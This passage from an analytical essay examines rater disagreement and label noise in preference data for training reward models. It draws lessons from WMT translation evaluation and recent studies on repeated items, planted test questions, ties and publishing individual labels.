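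Kreutzer and colleagues made part of this argument in 2020. They cited low agreement in translation evaluation as a reason to expect noisy feedback from the users of chatbots and translation services. They also complained that researchers had recommended comparisons for training language models without evaluating how reliable they were. (This was a little unfair, since *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which they cited, had reported significant disagreement between raters.)

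### How well the premises hold

Agreement was weak even among researchers, whose average κ never rose much above 0.4. But κ depends on the translations as well as the raters. The same raters will show high agreement if a developer asks them to compare good responses with terrible ones.

There is much less evidence that comparing caused the disagreement. WMT's raters had to read about 140 words spread over seven texts, with no guidance on what to value, but comparisons don't have to be set up that way. When Song and colleagues had the same translators evaluate translations in several formats, agreement was at least as high with two translations side by side as with one at a time. In both side-by-side formats, agreement was highest for the shortest segments. They suspect that raters struggle to weigh accuracy and style across two long texts at once.

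If longer texts are harder to judge, preference data may be harder to judge than WMT's sentences were. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a response averages about 1,700 characters and the conversation before it about 2,600. Two responses and their context would come to around 1,000 words of ordinary English.

It is also unclear whether any other format did better than ranking. Direct assessment and error marking both had successes, but each came with new raters, instructions or checks, so the format may not be the reason. WMT has since gone back to showing several translations on one screen. In 2026, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* still described human evaluation of translation as unreliable, partly because raters differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency.

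Preference data resembles the WMT rankings. Lambert describes training on rankings as common practice. Even when raters say how much better a response is, developers often record only which one they preferred, much as WMT discarded the gaps between ranks. However, raters now usually compare two outputs instead of five, and sometimes they asked the question themselves.

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. The model wrote one answer with access to personal facts about the user and the other without. Agreement between raters would mean little here, because nobody else can say which answer a particular user prefers, but self-consistency still matters. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they preferred the same response in only 51 of 75 cases (68%), although the researchers had selected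 pairs with substantial differences. WMT's raters repeated their own labels about 70% of the time in 2016, though the two figures treat ties differently.

Developers should therefore expect inconsistent judgments, given the direct evidence from preference data as well as the WMT precedent. The case for copying WMT's remedies is weaker. WMT's biggest change was to replace comparisons with a rating scale. Doing the same for preference data makes sense only if comparing caused the low agreement and rating fixed it, and those are the two weakest premises in the argument. WMT's smaller precautions, such as repeating items, don't depend on either premise.

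### Averages and single prompts

The argument also doesn't account for how the judgments are used. WMT needed one average per system, while a reward model has to learn which response is better for a given prompt. In the earlier example, where system A won 55% of comparisons regardless of the sentence, the ranking was right even though κ was 0. A reward model trained on the same judgments could learn only that A's outputs tend to be better, not when B's output is the better choice.

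Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons of two models, spread evenly over 100 kinds of prompt. The standard error of the overall win rate is half a percentage point, so a model that wins 55% is clearly ahead. Each kind of prompt has only 100 comparisons, which gives a standard error of 5 points, so a model that wins 55% of them may be ahead by luck.

One argument for using noisy comparisons is that a reward model also averages, because every pair trains the same network. If thousands of pairs contrast a response that answers the question with one that evades it, the correctly labeled pairs all adjust the network in the same direction, and the occasional wrong label has little effect.

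The Bradley–Terry model supports this reply when errors are random. Suppose people prefer a response with probability $P$, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels gets reversed at random. The response then wins with probability

$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P.$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $P'$ is above one half whenever $P$ is. For example, if $P$ is 0.90 and a fifth of the labels are reversed, $P'$ is 0.74. The best-fitting gap between the two rewards shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but the same response still has the higher reward.

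The best evidence from real raters comes from *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of models for a social chat application. Three people judged each pair of responses, and the developers trained reward models on different selections of their labels. This table shows how often the reward model that compares two responses matched the human label:

| Labels used for training | Test on one random label per pair | Test on pairs with unanimous labels |
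|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels for every pair | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.7% | 72.5% |

One random label per pair worked about as well as unanimous labels, and the same was true of a reward model that scores single responses. This is good evidence that a reward model can learn despite disagreement among annotators. But training clearly helped only on unanimous pairs, which are presumably the easy ones, and added at most 2.4 points on the mixed test. The developers attribute this to noise in the test labels, but the reward models may also have learned little about close pairs. The developers also warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement than judgments of how engaging a response is.

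Experiments with artificial noise give similar results. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making a quarter of the training labels random lowered a reward model's RewardBench score from 84.3% to 80.4%, and making half random lowered it to 75.7%. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and added enough noise to reverse 33.6% of its choices. They then trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to select responses. With or without noise, the quality of the selected responses, as judged by the large model, rose roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

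The gain grows slowly. If it were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%. The noisy results also fitted the curve slightly less well, and Aouad and colleagues suspect that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out. Noise can lower the whole curve without changing its shape, so a similar curve doesn't show that noise is harmless.

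### When the errors don't cancel out

A reward model can average only over examples that resemble each other. *CharacterFlywheel* describes repeatedly adding new batches of preference data. One reward model matched 72.5% of the labels in the latest batch it had been trained on, but only 57.2% in the next batch. Earlier examples evidently didn't help much with new ones, even though the guidelines for raters stayed consistent.

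Errors may also be concentrated on certain pairs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, and trained reward models on the altered data. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Wu interprets this as a loss of signal that the usual accuracy test barely detects, but the calculation above shows that random errors should shrink the gap even if the reward model still orders the responses correctly.

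Wu's test with targeted errors is more worrying. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps flipped 40% of the small model's preferences, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps flipped only 23%. People also find close pairs hardest to judge. Still, Wu reversed every label in the targeted group. Raters who couldn't tell two responses apart would choose the "wrong" one about half the time, which would do less damage.

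Raters' errors can also be biased in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Raters who scored similar prompts more consistently gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. The scale's upper limit may explain part of this pattern, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if careless or undecided raters really are more permissive, adding more of them will not correct the average.

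Finally, WMT only published its rankings, while developers train a language model to get high scores from the reward model. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models tend to memorize errors in their data and that training a language model on their scores amplifies those errors. In one update described in *CharacterFlywheel*, a reward model scored the new version's responses higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. But in a trial with real users, one measure of engagement hardly changed and the other fell by 2.9%. The developers blamed overfitting to the reward model, though they didn't trace the problem to disagreement between raters.

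### Disagreement over what makes a good answer

WMT's raters could check a translation against a source sentence and a reference translation. The reference was sometimes wrong, as in the sentence about the Slovenian tunnel, but it usually showed who had done what to whom. Raters judging advice about a quarrel with a parent have no reference answer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical.

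Some of this disagreement reflects different values. Suppose 60% of people want blunt advice, 40% want gentle advice, and everyone always chooses the kind they want. The Bradley–Terry model gives the blunt response a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. It would give the same lead if everyone were nearly indifferent and chose bluntness 60% of the time. A language model trained towards the highest reward would move towards bluntness in both cases, even though in the first case this would serve 40% of people badly.

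Standardization can't resolve disagreement between groups of raters, because it leaves each rater's order of preference unchanged. Developers also shouldn't remove the disagreement by filtering out the minority. They first need to know that the groups exist, and could then train separate reward models for them, let users choose, or decide openly that one kind of answer is better.

Some disagreements come from inconsistent ratings rather than differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues showed a rater the same exchange three times, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help, and the rater scored it 10, 50 and 100. Fitting a personal reward model to those scores would be pointless. WMT's precautions are useful mainly because they can help developers tell unstable answers from lasting differences between people.

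### Repeated and planted items

Repeating some items adds little work. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the 75 repeats made up 7% of the judgments collected. Participants who had originally called a response "much better" chose the same response again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". The researchers then restricted their reward model's training and testing to "much better" pairs, which left 291 of 673 preferences. That was a drastic step to take on this evidence, because with only 75 repeats, a 15-point gap could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17).

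Most preference datasets can't be checked even this way. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the same person rarely judges the same output twice in the more widely used ones. They found repeats in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, and examined 44 cases in which a rater's two scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is.

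Repeats also miss some problems. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "long" will pass every consistency check.

Planted items with a known answer can catch careless raters, as WMT's hidden references and damaged translations did. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested two kinds of planted item with 90 raters. One kind stated which answer to select. The other was an ordinary comparison whose answer was very clear according to a reward model. Raters who got all the planted items right did better on the remaining comparisons than those who missed at least one, and this difference was larger when the planted items were ordinary comparisons. An item that states the right answer probably tests only whether the rater is reading.

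Liu and colleagues conclude that planted items should have nearly certain answers and look like the other items. They recommend using a few tens of them, or up to a hundred, and having experts check the ones the reward model selects. As with WMT's damage check, a rater can pass without being able to judge between two good responses. Letting a reward model choose the test is also somewhat circular, since raters with unusual but reasonable tastes may fail it.

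In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model, raters who are paid a bonus for reaching a fixed pass mark reduce their effort until they only just expect to pass. Adding test items then helps much less than ordinary statistics would suggest.

### Ties and strength of preference

If raters can't declare a tie, they have to guess when two responses are equally good, and the guess looks like any other preference in the data. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets rarely let raters say they are indifferent. *SoliReward* (2025), a study of reward models for generated video, attributes noise in the labels to forced choices between similar outputs.

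People use ties sensibly on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare unnamed models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models, and 21.1% for pairs that were nearly level. Dropping the ties makes models look easier to tell apart than they are. If A wins 45 comparisons, B wins 35 and 20 are ties, A's win rate is 56% without the ties and 55% if each tie counts as half a win. Training can also count ties as half a win, by giving each tied pair a target of one half.

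A tie option has drawbacks, because raters set different thresholds for calling a tie and a lazy rater can use it to avoid thinking. There seems to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which the same people judged the same responses with and without a tie option and researchers trained reward models on both sets of labels.

Researchers have tested strength of preference more directly, with mixed results. Weighting preferences by strength helped in NVIDIA's 2024 experiment. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, a dataset with four judgments per pair, in which raters marked each preference as slight or clear. Adding these strength ratings raised the reward model's RewardBench score by 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.41). *ResponseRank* compared strengths only within each rater's own judgments, so one person's "clear" didn't have to mean the same as another's. WMT's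 standardization serves the same purpose.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, one company supplied the raters for general, scientific and coding prompts, and another supplied them for prompts in languages other than English. The first group most often called a response "better", while the second group's overall preferences clustered around no difference. The researchers suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, and that the non-English prompts may have been easier, which would make the responses more alike.

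### Assigning responses to raters and writing down the criteria

A balanced assignment, in which both companies' raters judged some of the same prompts, could have shown whether the difference came from the raters or the material. WMT had a similar problem when its whole-document batches no longer included every system's output. Song and colleagues avoided it by having the same three translators judge every system's version of a document.

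Comparing responses directly removes some of this problem, because a harsh rater is harsh on both responses, but it doesn't remove differences in taste. If people who like short answers judge most of the coding prompts, the reward model may wrongly learn that coding prompts call for short answers. Spreading raters evenly across prompts would reduce this, but it isn't always possible, since experts in one subject or language can't judge everything.

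No preference study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly tested how responses are assigned to raters. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) tested a related choice, which pairs of responses to show. When judgments were scarce, selecting informative pairs gave better annotations than choosing pairs at random. This is similar to how TrueSkill prioritizes closely matched systems, but it doesn't address who should judge each pair. The effect of on-screen order is easier to check. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the average judgment on a scale from −3 to 3 was −0.003, so raters hardly favored either position overall.

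Written criteria would probably have helped WMT, whose instructions didn't cover how to weigh grammar against meaning. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines required raters to penalize responses in the wrong language and to check whether code had enough comments and followed established style. A similar rule for translations in the wrong alphabet could have helped WMT's English–Serbian raters in 2025.

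*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) provides indirect evidence that instructions matter. It found that in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, people often preferred responses that validated what the user had said, but in Community Alignment they often preferred the less validating response. The researchers attribute the difference partly to how each dataset was collected. The users and prompts also differed, so this isn't a controlled test. There seems to be no recent study that varied only the written criteria and then trained reward models on the results.

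Clearer criteria can also raise agreement by telling raters which answer to prefer. If the guidelines tell everyone to prefer blunt advice, the data will no longer show the preference of the 40% who wanted gentle advice. A developer may reasonably choose this, but κ would be higher only because raters had followed instructions.

### Publishing the individual labels

Because WMT published its raters' judgments, Lopez, Hopkins and May, and Knowles could question its rankings. MultiPref's four labels per pair likewise made the *ResponseRank* experiment possible. A dataset that records only the preferred response for each pair doesn't show whether the raters were unanimous or split three to two.

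Agreement figures should be reported with the level expected by chance. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports chance agreement, raw agreement and κ together, although its four judges were language models. They agreed 84.3% of the time on whether an answer was faithful to its sources, but κ was lower for this question than for the others, which can happen when most judgments fall into one category. The study also checked how much the disagreements mattered for training and found that using different judges' labels reversed only 1.2% of the final preferences.

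Published labels are most useful when they include those the developers rejected. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted κ of 0.89, but NVIDIA calculated it after the same kind of filtering it used for its 2024 dataset. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) later used the dataset's individual labels to test whether strong preferences are more reproducible. It held back one rater's judgment and looked at cases where the remaining raters all preferred the same response. When their preference was moderate or strong, the held-back rater always agreed.

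NVIDIA's filter may explain that perfect score. It kept only judgments within two points of each other, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. If two raters choose 2, a third judgment within two points of theirs must be at least 1, so it favors the same response. The held-back rater could disagree only when the others had a slight preference. If the audit used the filtered judgments, the filter guaranteed the 100%.
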